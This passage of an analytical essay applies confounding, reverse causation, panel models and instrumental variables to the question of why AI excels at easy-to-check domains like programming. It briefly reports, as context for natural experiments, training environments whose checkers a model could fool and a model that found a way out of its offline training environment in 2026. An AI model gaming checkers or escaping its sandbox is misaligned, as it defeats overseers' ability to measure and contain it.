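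OpenAI has confirmed part of this in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper that used chess puzzles as one test of whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. According to the appendix, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in Portable Game Notation, the standard format for recording a game's moves. Only games by players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player, were included, so someone at OpenAI chose the games with some care.

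The appendix gives neither the number of games nor a comparison with GPT-3.5's data, so it doesn't support "huge" or "more than before". It does cite the pretraining on chess games as a reason to expect good results on the puzzles without further training. This is some evidence that the games mattered, but it doesn't show how much.

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is also less clear than Karpathy's account suggests. In September 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested several OpenAI models against chess engines. He estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of holding a conversation, played at about 1750 Elo. The chat models, including GPT-4, made illegal moves far more often. So at least one GPT-3.5 model played well when it received a game as a list of moves, and the size of the gain depends on which versions someone compares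 and how they prompt them.

The omitted-variable formula applies here too, with the model's generation in place of verification ease. If GPT-4 had more chess data than its predecessor, an observer who didn't know this would attribute the whole gain in chess to the new generation's greater general ability. The bias would be the effect of each unit of chess data multiplied by the increase in chess data between generations, and neither number is public.

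The academic study *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports its training data in the detail outsiders would need to test how that data affects a model's ability. Its pretraining set was 54 billion tokens of games played on the chess site Lichess in 2022, sampled so that the players' average ratings were spread evenly from 800 to 3000. Its post-training set was 156,000 Lichess puzzles in five bands of difficulty. Because these amounts are known, another group could halve the games, keep the puzzles the same and measure what changes, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-4.

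### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

An analyst who cannot measure a factor can still ask how strong it would need to be to overturn her result. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this approach in 1959 to study smoking. Some scientists suspected that a hidden trait, perhaps a gene, caused people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Cornfield's group showed that if smoking were harmless and smokers still had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people found that plausible. Statisticians call this approach sensitivity analysis.

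Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a version for regression in *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020). It depends on two shares. One is the share of the variation in the supposed cause that the hidden factor accounts for. The other is the share of the variation in the outcome that it accounts for, out of what the regression has left unexplained. Their robustness value is the size at which two equal shares would be just enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error, df is the degrees of freedom and f² = t²/df, the robustness value is

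½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

An analyst who regresses capability on verification ease across seven domains might get t = 3. Fitting a slope and an intercept leaves five degrees of freedom, so f² = t²/5 = 1.8. The robustness value is ½ × (√(3.24 + 7.2) − 1.8), or about 0.72. If unreported training effort explains less than 72% of the variation in verification ease, and less than 72% of the variation in capability that verification ease leaves unexplained, it can't reduce the estimated slope to zero, though it could still make it much smaller.

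A threshold of 72% sounds reassuring, and in many fields it would be, because hidden factors that strong are rare. For AI domains it is much less so. If effort has a correlation of 0.9 with verification ease, it accounts for 81% of the variation in it, which is already above the threshold. The two shares also don't have to be equal. The estimate reaches zero when

R_C × R_V/(1 − R_V) = f²,

where R_V is the share for verification ease and R_C is the share for capability. With R_V at 0.81, effort would need to account for only 42% of the remaining variation in capability. At a correlation of 0.95 it would need only 19%. If the correlation were 0.7, by contrast, no amount of influence on capability would be enough. The conclusion therefore depends on how closely effort follows verification ease, which an outsider can't calculate without the spending figures that companies keep private.

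Using the robustness value to judge the threat from unreported effort also makes sense only if effort is a confounder. If developers put more effort into a domain because its answers are easy to check, the simple slope is already the total effect of easy checking and needs no adjustment. An analyst can't determine from the calculation which case applies.

The robustness value of 0.72 is high partly because there are few domains. With five degrees of freedom, t reaches 3 only if verification ease accounts for 64% of the variation in capability, so any result that passes an ordinary significance test will have a high robustness value. In Cinelli and Hazlett's main example, a survey of attitudes to peace among people from Darfur, t was about 4.2 with 783 degrees of freedom, and the robustness value was only 0.14. The survey gave much stronger evidence against chance, but a weaker hidden factor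 could have overturned its result.

The AI result would also easily lose its statistical significance. Adding any measure of effort to the regression uses up one degree of freedom. Even if that measure explained nothing, t would fall from 3 to 2.68, below the 2.78 that a two-sided 5% test requires with four degrees of freedom. Cinelli and Hazlett's second robustness value, the strength a hidden factor needs to make a result insignificant, is zero for t = 3 across seven domains.

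## Investment that follows success

Even if every developer published exactly what it spent on training in each domain, an analyst who included that spending in a regression still couldn't tell how much of AI's strength in programming came from it. Developers may spend more on programming partly because AI is already good at it. Economists call this reverse causation: the outcome influences the supposed cause.

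### How success attracts training effort

The loop starts when a developer trains a model on several domains and the model learns one of them well. The developer sells a product built on that ability, earns money from it, and finds out from customers' use where the model still fails. The developer then spends more on that domain, the model gets better at it, and the next product sells better.

Anthropic is the best-documented case. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In mid-2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told John Collison, host of the podcast Cheeky Pint, that coding was the fastest-growing use of its models.

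Amodei also explained why a company that sells access to a model would want its own products. He said it can be hard to know "where the model really needs to go" without direct contact with users. He thought many models seemed good at coding but not in ways that mattered to the people using them. Anthropic has a lot of information about how people use its models. Anthropic (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, its coding agent. The analysis covers how people use the tool, so it isn't evidence that the company trained on those sessions. But even without training on them, a developer can learn what to work on next by counting where users get stuck.

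Success can also slow training for a while. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, Amodei said that a developer has to buy its compute before it knows how much customers will want. If demand is higher than forecast, serving customers takes up compute that would have gone to research. He also described the gains from reinforcement learning as log-linear, meaning each doubling of training adds about the same improvement. A developer that keeps investing in its best domain therefore gets less improvement from each additional dollar.

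### Programming and the developer's own work

AI companies write a lot of software, so a better coding model helps them build the next model. Hardly any other domain gives them this reason to invest. Amodei told Patel that coding models were making Anthropic's work about 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Mint figures count code, which is a poor measure of research progress, and Amodei calls the share of lines that AI writes a very weak criterion.

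Patel doubted the speed-up, citing a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. Who is right hardly matters for the feedback loop, because a company that believes coding models speed up its research will invest in them either way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan built around using AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals.

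This motive makes spending hard to divide by domain. A coding model that lets researchers work faster also speeds up their work on law or medicine, and Amodei expects AI's progress in coding to spread to everything else in this way. An accountant could reasonably assign the cost of training that model to programming alone or to every domain.

### Two equations

Let C be a domain's capability and E the training effort that developers put into it. The loop needs one equation for each direction of influence:

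C = aE + u

E = bC + v

Here a is the capability gained from one more unit of effort, and b is the effort that one more unit of capability attracts. The term u covers everything else that affects capability, such as plentiful text, and v covers everything else that affects effort, such as a founder's enthusiasm for a subject. Suppose that u and v are unrelated, with variances σᵤ² and σᵥ², and that ab is less than 1, so that each round of feedback adds less than the one before.

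Solving the two equations together gives

C = (u + av)/(1 − ab) and E = (v + bu)/(1 − ab).

An analyst who predicts capability from effort gets a slope equal to the covariance of C and E divided by the variance of E. The factor 1 − ab cancels, which leaves

slope = (aσᵥ² + bσᵤ²)/(σᵥ² + b²σᵤ²).

She wants to know a. The slope equals a if b is zero, and it is too high whenever b is positive.

Suppose that effort does nothing (a = 0), that each unit of capability attracts one unit of effort (b = 1) and that the two variances are equal. The slope is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The analyst finds that each extra unit of effort goes with half a unit of capability, although other causes produced all the capability and effort only responded to it.

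More domains would not help her. If σᵤ² and σᵥ² are both 1 in that world, capability has a variance of 1, effort has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. All three figures are the same in a world where effort raises capability (a = 0.5) and success does not attract effort (b = 0), if σᵤ² is 0.5 and σᵥ² is 2. If u and v follow normal distributions, the two worlds produce data with the same distribution.

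The analyst has three figures and four unknowns: a, b and the two variances. She can still narrow the range by assuming that neither effect is negative, which in this example puts a between 0 and 0.5 and b between 0 and 1.

The feedback also undermines the usual way of measuring the direct effect of easy checking, which compares domains that received equal effort. Suppose that one unit of verification ease, V, adds one unit of capability (C = V + u), that effort adds nothing, and that effort follows capability (E = C + v). Let u and v again have equal variances, and let neither be related to V. A regression of capability on V and E then gives each a coefficient of 0.5. It wrongly attributes half of the effect of easy checking to effort, even though effort is measured perfectly.

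### An early lead that grows

The loop also magnifies any head start. In the two-equation model, a domain with one extra unit of u ends up with 1/(1 − ab) extra units of capability, which is 1.33 if a and b are both 0.5. If developers respond twice as strongly to success in programming because they use the results themselves, b is 1 there and the gain is 2 units.

With a steeper response, a small lead keeps growing. Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on early events that may have been accidental. Suppose two domains are equally easy to check and have capabilities of 12 and 10. In each round, developers divide their effort in proportion to the square of each domain's current capability, and their effort adds 10 points of progress, split the same way. In the first round the squares are 144 and 100, so the stronger domain gets 144/244 of the 10 points, or about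 5.9.

| | Stronger domain | Weaker domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| After round 1 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| After round 2 | 24.1 | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| After round 3 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 9.0 |

The final 9-point gap comes entirely from the initial 2-point gap, which might have arisen because someone happened to publish a good dataset for one of the domains. If the other domain had started 2 points ahead, it would have finished 9 points ahead.

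The square matters a lot in this example. If developers shared effort in proportion to capability itself, the gap would be 4.7 after three rounds, and the stronger domain would still be 1.2 times as capable as the weaker one, rather than 1.42 times. If developers used the square but adjusted the shares continuously instead of once a round, the weaker domain would never get past 60, however much the other one improved.

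Path dependence can reverse the apparent effect of easy checking. Suppose the weaker domain is easier to check, which multiplies its weight in the sharing rule by 1.1. After three rounds, it has 22.6 points and the stronger domain has 29.4. An analyst comparing the two would conclude that easy checking hinders progress.

Nobody outside the companies knows how strongly they respond to success. Patel noted, as evidence against strong feedback, that the leading developers keep overtaking one another. If good coding models greatly helped a company build better ones, the leading company should have pulled away. Amodei answered that the advantage was real but had until recently been too small to notice. A successful coding product may also prompt rival companies to invest in coding, which would keep the companies close together while the gap between programming and neglected domains grew.

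### The reasons developers give

In an April post, Karpathy (2026) wrote that "revenue/TAM dictates" which tasks the leading developers include in reinforcement learning. TAM, or total addressable market, is the most that customers might spend on a type of product. If effort follows revenue, it is part of the feedback loop, because revenue depends on how good the product already is. If effort follows market size, market value is a confounder, because the market for software was huge before any language model could program. Karpathy's phrase covers both possibilities, and he was describing these companies from the outside, without access to their budgets.

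Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already had models that were good at coding when, around the beginning of 2025, he decided they could noticeably speed up the company's own research. He encouraged staff to experiment, and the internal tool spread quickly, so Anthropic released it as Claude Code. He said staff know what the model needs because they both build it and use it. He called this a "feedback loop" and gave it as the reason Anthropic launched a coding product and not a pharmaceutical company, despite his own background in biology.

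Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) makes the decision sound less deliberate. Claude Code began as a side project of an engineer, Boris Cherny, who recalled Amodei asking whether he was forcing colleagues to use it. In both accounts, the models could code and staff were using the tool before the company made it a major product. But both men were explaining the success afterward, when it is easy to remember a lucky experiment as a strategy.

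Some of Anthropic's choices don't follow revenue. Amodei told Collison that the company works on science and biomedicine "out of proportion to its immediate profitability". Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, and he said that earning $200 million from a coding start-up would have taken about a tenth of the effort.

Amodei attributed most of the growth in coding revenue to the customers. Programmers are socially and technically close to the people who build AI, and they try new tools right away, while banks and insurers take much longer. Programming could therefore have attracted more money than banking even if the models had been equally good at both.

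### Programming ability since 2021

Reverse causation requires that AI was fairly good at programming before developers invested most heavily in it. The history of the past few years largely supports this.

In 2020 OpenAI found that GPT-3 could write simple Python functions, although the company had not specifically trained it to program. Its researchers then trained a GPT model further on public code from GitHub, using ordinary next-token prediction and no reinforcement learning. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none, as Mark Chen and colleagues reported in July 2021. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2% of them at least once.

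GitHub began testing Copilot, a code-completion tool built on Codex, about a week before the paper came out, and started charging individual programmers for it in June 2022. Google's DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each contest problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, and performed about as well as the median human contestant. Easy checking helped AlphaCode mainly by filtering its answers after training.

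OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It solved 67% of the HumanEval coding problems on the first attempt, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5, but its rating on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. Models of that period could write short, familiar functions but could not solve hard problems. They were still useful enough to sell, and by January 2024 GitHub Copilot had more than 1.3 million paying subscribers.

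In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent language model publicly described as trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. OpenAI put it in the 89th percentile on Codeforces problems, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, its main model at the time. The length of tasks that models could finish also grew quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at about four minutes of human work for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

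Customers were therefore already paying for programming ability before large-scale reinforcement learning, which fits the feedback account. But models' success at the long tasks and hard problems that make programming stand out today came later, so effort could also have contributed substantially. Developers rarely say when they began this kind of training on code, so the boundary between the two periods is approximate.

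In mathematics, by contrast, the large investment seems to have come before both the ability and the sales. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests and later moved on to code, though few customers were paying for competition mathematics in 2024.

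### Investing in expected success

Even a complete timeline of investment and progress would not show which influenced the other. People buy Christmas cards before Christmas every year, but the cards do not cause Christmas. Developers likewise invest in domains where they expect progress, so investment can come first even when the progress would have happened without it.

Suppose a developer can foresee part of next year's capability in each domain and spends in proportion to it. Next year's capability is F + w, where F is the part the developer foresees and w is the part it doesn't. This year's effort is F + v, where v covers its other reasons for spending. Effort has no effect on capability. If F, v and w are uncorrelated, and F and v have the same variance, a regression of next year's capability on this year's effort still has a slope of 0.5. This is the same wrong answer as before, even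 though the analyst measured effort a year before capability.

AI companies do plan this way. Amodei said that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so at the start of 2026 Anthropic was deciding how much compute to have in 2027. Using invented figures, he described to Collison a company that earns $200 million in 2024 from one model while spending $1 billion to train the next. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, against revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. These company-wide totals show that Anthropic invests based on forecasts, but its spending on each domain may still respond to recent results, because it can move compute between domains much faster than it can build a data centre.

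Capability that comes before the main investment is also ambiguous. A developer may spend a little on ten domains, see which improve, and then spend a lot on the best two. The early successes would come before the large budgets, as in the feedback account, but the developer would be choosing those domains because effort works well there. High capability before the big investment would then be a sign that a is large.

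### If investment follows verification ease

Someone who favours the verification account can accept this whole loop. On this view, a developer's small trials succeed in programming because a computer can easily check the answers, and the sales, usage data and larger budgets all follow from that. The loop is then part of how easy checking raises capability. Chance might decide which of two equally checkable domains gets ahead, but neither would be hard to check.

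Mathematics is the best evidence for this reply. Robin Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that the world's demand for mathematical consulting is far too small to support a country that specialised in it. Revenue can therefore hardly explain why developers started with mathematics, but how easily answers can be checked could. Amodei's stated aim of training on many tasks so that the skills generalise also gives developers a reason to use whatever is easiest to check. However, developers may also have chosen mathematics for prestige, since olympiad medals bring a company a lot of it.

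Karpathy's advice to start-ups suggests otherwise. The AI-written summary of his Sequoia interview recommends that founders look for domains that are "valuable, verifiable, and undertrained". If developers invested wherever checking was easy and customers would pay, such domains should be rare, unless developers haven't reached them yet. In *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy (2026) says he has a very valuable example in mind but declines to name it, so others can't check it.

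If investment follows success rather than ease of verification, even a good contract checker might go unused until some company happened to do well with contracts.

To separate the two accounts, an analyst could compare two domains that are equally easy to check, where a chance event has made models better at one. If developers then spend more on the stronger domain, they are responding to success. She could also compare two domains where models are equally good but one is easier to check. If developers spend more on that one, they are responding to how easy it is to check or to the progress they expect from it. She would need an outside event that changed one factor but not the other, which economists call an instrument. To tell whether developers were reacting to past success or anticipating future success, she would also need dated budgets and, ideally, forecasts they wrote before spending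 the money.

A slowdown in sales of coding tools could provide a rough test of whether developers' investment follows revenue or ease of verification. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives Anthropic's quarterly revenue as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Zvi expects growth to pick up again, and attributes the slower third-quarter growth partly to models that compared less well with OpenAI's. If demand levels off, code will still be just as easy to check. A developer that follows revenue should move effort to other domains, while one that follows ease of verification should keep training on code for as long as the model improves. But a developer that wants better coding models for its own research would also stay with code,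 so only a move away from code would be informative.

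## Records and natural experiments that could separate the causes

Sales of coding tools may not slow down, and a slowdown would be only one event. Researchers could learn more from records that AI developers already keep, and from events that changed training in some domains but not others. Neither source requires a new training run.

### A record of training effort

The most useful record would be a table with one row for each model release in each domain, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in legal drafting. It would contain four measures of training effort.

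| Measure | What the developer would count | How the raw figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning compute | Computing time spent on attempts at the domain's tasks | It may include compute for monitoring |
| Training environments | Environments in use during the run | Some may be broken |
| Paid expert hours | Hours of writing tasks, answers and grades | An hour from a specialist may be worth several from a generalist |
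| Pretraining tokens | Text about the domain, after removing duplicates | It measures data abundance as well as effort |

Recent disclosures show that the first two problems are real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a developer counted that compute as training, a domain would appear to receive more effort whenever monitoring expanded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and checkers that a model could fool. A simple count of environments would have included the flagged ones.

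Developers would also need to date each entry and attach the forecast behind it.

Companies disclose so little publicly that confidential access may be the only realistic way to get these figures. METR obtained such access in 2026 to examine whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, its staff reviewed data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders with private records can therefore try to estimate how much each cause contributed, though METR did so for the whole company and not by domain.

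The public can't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

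A table of effort by domain would probably be just as sensitive. An evaluator could keep the table private and publish only the estimated effect of effort, or a company could release the figures for models it has retired. Amodei has also proposed that US law give independent assessors the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The assessors would check safety rules, but their access would also let them compile an effort record.

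An accurate record would remove the bias from unreported effort, but it would not add domains or improve the scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### Following the same domains across releases

With an effort record, an analyst could compare each domain with itself as developers release new models. Economists call data that follow the same units over time a panel. The simplest panel model is

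C = α(domain) + λ(developer, release) + βE + ε.

C is a model's score in one domain, and E is the training effort that went into that domain. Each domain has its own constant, α, which covers everything that makes it permanently easier or harder for AI. Each release also has a constant, λ, which covers whatever makes that model better or worse at everything. β is the effect of one more unit of effort, and ε is the remaining error.

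An example with invented numbers shows how the model works.

| | First release | Second release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on programming | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Programming score | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Effort on legal drafting | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Legal drafting score | 40 | 50 | +10 |

Programming received two more units of extra effort than legal drafting and gained 10 more points, so β is 5. Effort explains 15 of programming's 20 extra points and 5 of legal drafting's 10. The remaining 5 points in each domain are general improvement, which is included in λ.

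After subtracting the effect of effort, programming still starts 15 points ahead (50 against 35). Those 15 points could come from easier checking, more public text or any other lasting difference between the two domains, and the panel can't be used to separate these causes. Suppose the analyst adds a term θV for verification ease. If V never changes within a domain, she can choose any value of θ, subtract θV from each domain's α and get the same predictions. Adding more releases would therefore not identify the effect of verification ease.

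She can still test whether an extra unit of effort raises scores more in easy-to-check domains by adding a term κ(E × V), which changes whenever effort changes, even if V does not. A positive κ would mean that effort does raise scores more in those domains, which is close to Wei's original claim about ease of training. But some other lasting trait that goes with easy checking, such as exact rules, could also make effort more effective, and only more domains would help to separate the two.

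Three other problems affect the estimate of β:

- **Transfer.** If effort in one domain raises scores in every other domain by 40% as much, λ absorbs that shared gain, and the estimate is only 60% of the true effect within a domain.
- **Errors in the effort record.** Suppose true effort has a variance of 1 across domains and the errors have a variance of 0.1. In a comparison at one moment, 91% of the variation in recorded effort is real. If each domain's effort has a correlation of 0.8 from one release to the next, changes in true effort have a variance of 0.4 and changes in the errors have a variance of 0.2. Only two-thirds of the variation is then real, and the estimate of β shrinks by a third.
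- **Investment that follows success.** If a lucky score leads a developer to spend more on a domain, the next score will tend to fall back just as effort rises, and the estimate will be too low. If developers instead spend where they correctly foresee progress, it will be too high.

### Automatic checking of mathematical proofs

To estimate how ease of verification affects AI capability, an analyst needs a domain where that ease has changed. A natural experiment is an outside event that changes one factor in some domains and not others, without researchers arranging it. Formal proof checking is a good candidate because programs such as Lean made some mathematics much easier to check.

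Lean can check a proof only after someone has written the relevant definitions in its language. Volunteers have built a large shared library of definitions, mathlib, which for years covered algebra well and partial differential equations thinly. An analyst could record when each field gained enough definitions to state typical research problems, then test models from before and after each date on problems from every field. People would grade ordinary written proofs in every field, so that the test stayed the same.

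Suppose scores rise from 30 to 70 in fields that gained definitions and from 30 to 55 in fields that did not. General progress would account for 25 points and easier checking for the other 15. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is more believable if they were improving at the same rate before one group gained definitions.

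Comparing fields within mathematics holds several confounders roughly constant, since no field of pure mathematics has a large market, but it doesn't hold training effort constant. Developers may have trained more on the fields that Lean could check, so the 15 points would be a total effect that includes any extra training. Volunteers may also have chosen fields that were easier to formalise for reasons that make them easier for AI too. And AI models can now write missing definitions, so their capability has begun to affect which fields are easy to check. For instance, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with Lean code in a field that mathlib covered thinly.

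The early results are ambiguous. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which practised by writing proofs that Lean checked, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, all in algebra or number theory. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two in combinatorics. Combinatorics problems are often awkward to state in Lean, but two failures are too few to show that this was the reason. The Google and OpenAI systems that solved five problems a year later wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so a model doesn't need Lean to write good proofs, though the companies may have used formal checking in training.

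### The arrival of reasoning models

Large-scale reinforcement learning, which became prominent with o1 in September 2024, made the ability to check answers more useful without making any domain easier to check. If ease of verification matters mainly through this kind of training, easy-to-check domains should have pulled further ahead after that date. OpenAI reported at the time that human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. This fits the verification account, but it also fits the effort account, because OpenAI chose which tasks to train on and probably chose ones it could check. An analyst with a record of effort could separate the two by looking for checkable domains that developers left out of this training. If those domains also pulled ahead, she would still have to ask how much of the gain was transfer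 from the domains that were trained.

### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some reinforcement learning for safety reasons. If the pauses affected some domains more than others, an analyst could compare how the more and less affected domains progressed in the next models. Nobody appears to have tried this.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Workloads that involved Astra or other cyber-related work were under the strictest security rules, and many stayed paused for longer. Anthropic paused its "higher-risk" training environments for several weeks and had resumed most reinforcement learning by 31 August.

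The pauses were short. Suppose a model normally gets 17 weeks of reinforcement learning, and each doubling of training adds five points to its score. Losing two weeks cuts training by 12% and lowers the score by about 0.9 points. On a 500-task benchmark, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A difference-in-differences estimate combines four scores, so its standard error is about 3.6 points if their errors are independent, which is four times the effect.

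Neither company has said how much training each domain lost. Anthropic's post doesn't identify the domains of the higher-risk environments. Cybersecurity is a reasonable guess, but an analyst would need the actual list.

The companies changed their safeguards at the same time. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, however capable it is. Anthropic was fixing or removing faulty environments and expanding its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended. A lower score after the pause could therefore come from less practice or from any of these changes.

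Cybersecurity poses a further problem for the comparison. OpenAI acted partly because Astra seemed unusually good at cybersecurity, so capability influenced which training stopped. This reverses the usual feedback loop, but it undermines the comparison just as much.

Anthropic's April freeze may be more informative about verification ease. The freeze changed one part of it directly, because repairing a checker that a model could fool makes verification more reliable. If Anthropic published the share of environments it repaired in each domain, an analyst could see whether the domains with the most repairs improved faster afterwards. But environment owners spent the month testing and fixing their work, which is also training effort.

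OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access has lasted longer than any of the pauses. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying its frontier models now practise on a cached copy of the web. On 20 September a model found a way out of this offline environment, and OpenAI paused frontier training again until 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports the restart. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* says the company will keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access.

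Training without live internet access should affect web research and computer use much more than mathematics, but the direction of the effect isn't clear. A cached website may differ from the real one, which widens Lee's gap between simulation and reality. But a developer can restart a cached site from the same point thousands of times, which is what Patel thought computer use lacked. A clear change in either direction would be evidence of which factor matters more. Another developer that kept live access would make a good comparison, but Anthropic has also begun restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

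Anthropic's latest delay is less useful for comparing domains. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining covers every domain at once, so λ would absorb most of the effect in the panel model.

### Instrumental variables

An outside event can also help to estimate the effect of effort when success attracts investment. Suppose some factor Z changes how much effort developers put into a domain but has no other connection with capability. The two equations for the feedback loop become

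C = aE + u

E = bC + cZ + v.

Solving the equations gives C = (acZ + u + av)/(1 − ab) and E = (cZ + v + bu)/(1 − ab). One more unit of Z therefore raises capability by ac/(1 − ab) and effort by c/(1 − ab). Dividing the first by the second leaves a, the effect of effort, however strong the feedback is. If domains with a high Z get four more units of effort and score eight points higher, each unit of effort raises the score by two points.

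Z is an instrument, or instrumental variable. It must noticeably change effort, be unrelated to the other causes of capability, and affect capability only through effort. An analyst can check the first condition with an effort record. A common rule of thumb is that the difference in effort should be at least 3.2 times its standard error, which is hard to achieve with six domains. The analyst has to justify the other two conditions mostly by argument.

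One candidate instrument is the size of a domain's market before language models existed, such as the total US wages of lawyers or programmers in 2019. AI capability can't have influenced wages in 2019, so this instrument avoids reverse causation. But it probably isn't valid, because a large market also gives firms a reason to write tests and documents, which raise capability without any spending by AI developers.

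Pay and ease of training may be less connected than this objection suggests. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rated 894 US occupations on how feasible it would be to train AI to do their tasks by reinforcement learning. After accounting for seniority, they found no clear relation between an occupation's rating and its average salary. But salary differs from market size, and the finding doesn't rule out a link between market size and the amount of text.

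Staff enthusiasm looks more promising as a natural experiment, because a hobby or a founder's old profession could lead a lab to put more effort into a domain for reasons unrelated to how well AI was already doing there. Enthusiasm may explain the chess data in GPT-4's training set and Anthropic's work on biomedicine. The main problem is that people also become enthusiastic about a domain after seeing a model do well in it. An analyst would therefore need written requests to work on a domain that predate the first trials of models there, and enough of them to compare many domains.

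The 2026 pauses fail the last condition in cybersecurity because the new refusal training directly lowers scores. They might pass in a domain where models rarely refuse requests, such as ordinary web browsing, if the companies disclosed how much training that domain lost. Choosing at random which domains receive extra effort would provide the best instrument, but a developer would have to do it.

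### Choosing tasks before knowing the scores

An effort record can't correct for benchmarks that leave out hard-to-check work. To correct for this, researchers could draw tasks at random from a list compiled without AI in mind. The obvious choice is O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Version 30.0 contains 17,951 tasks, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have already rated.

They had an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first exclude tasks that need a physical body, which removed 43.9% of them. The model then scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight traits. These include how reliably someone can verify the result, how cheaply a developer can simulate the setting and how finely feedback arrives. The index for a task is

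(average score − 1)/9 × 100.

Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average, 56.1, followed by office and administrative support at 53.2.

Random sampling would stop analysts from choosing domains that suit their explanation, bring in work that has no benchmark, and provide more independent units. The database has 22 major occupational groups, and pay, seniority and group together account for about 67% of the variation in the index between occupations. Because the other third remains, analysts would have some differences in ease of training to compare within a group.

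The traits still overlap, and a single component explains 69% of their variation. If all eight were equally correlated, the correlation between any two would be about 0.65 and each trait would have a variance inflation factor of about 2.5, compared with 10.3 in the earlier example of two closely matched factors.

A plain random sample of tasks would contain few of the cases that best separate the explanations. An older index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rates whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Power plant operators and railroad conductors rank low on that index and high on the newer one. Editors and physicists tend to show the reverse when the comparison covers only digital tasks. When it covers all tasks, occupations with these two kinds of disagreement hold only 5.4% and 3.3% of US positions. Researchers could instead divide the tasks into four groups, high or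 low on each index, and draw 100 at random from each.

Researchers would still have to turn each one-line task description into a test, with files to work on and experts to grade the result. Some tasks will be too hard to convert, and these are probably the hardest to check. Researchers should report how many tasks they dropped from each group, because replacing them without saying so would bring back the original selection problem.

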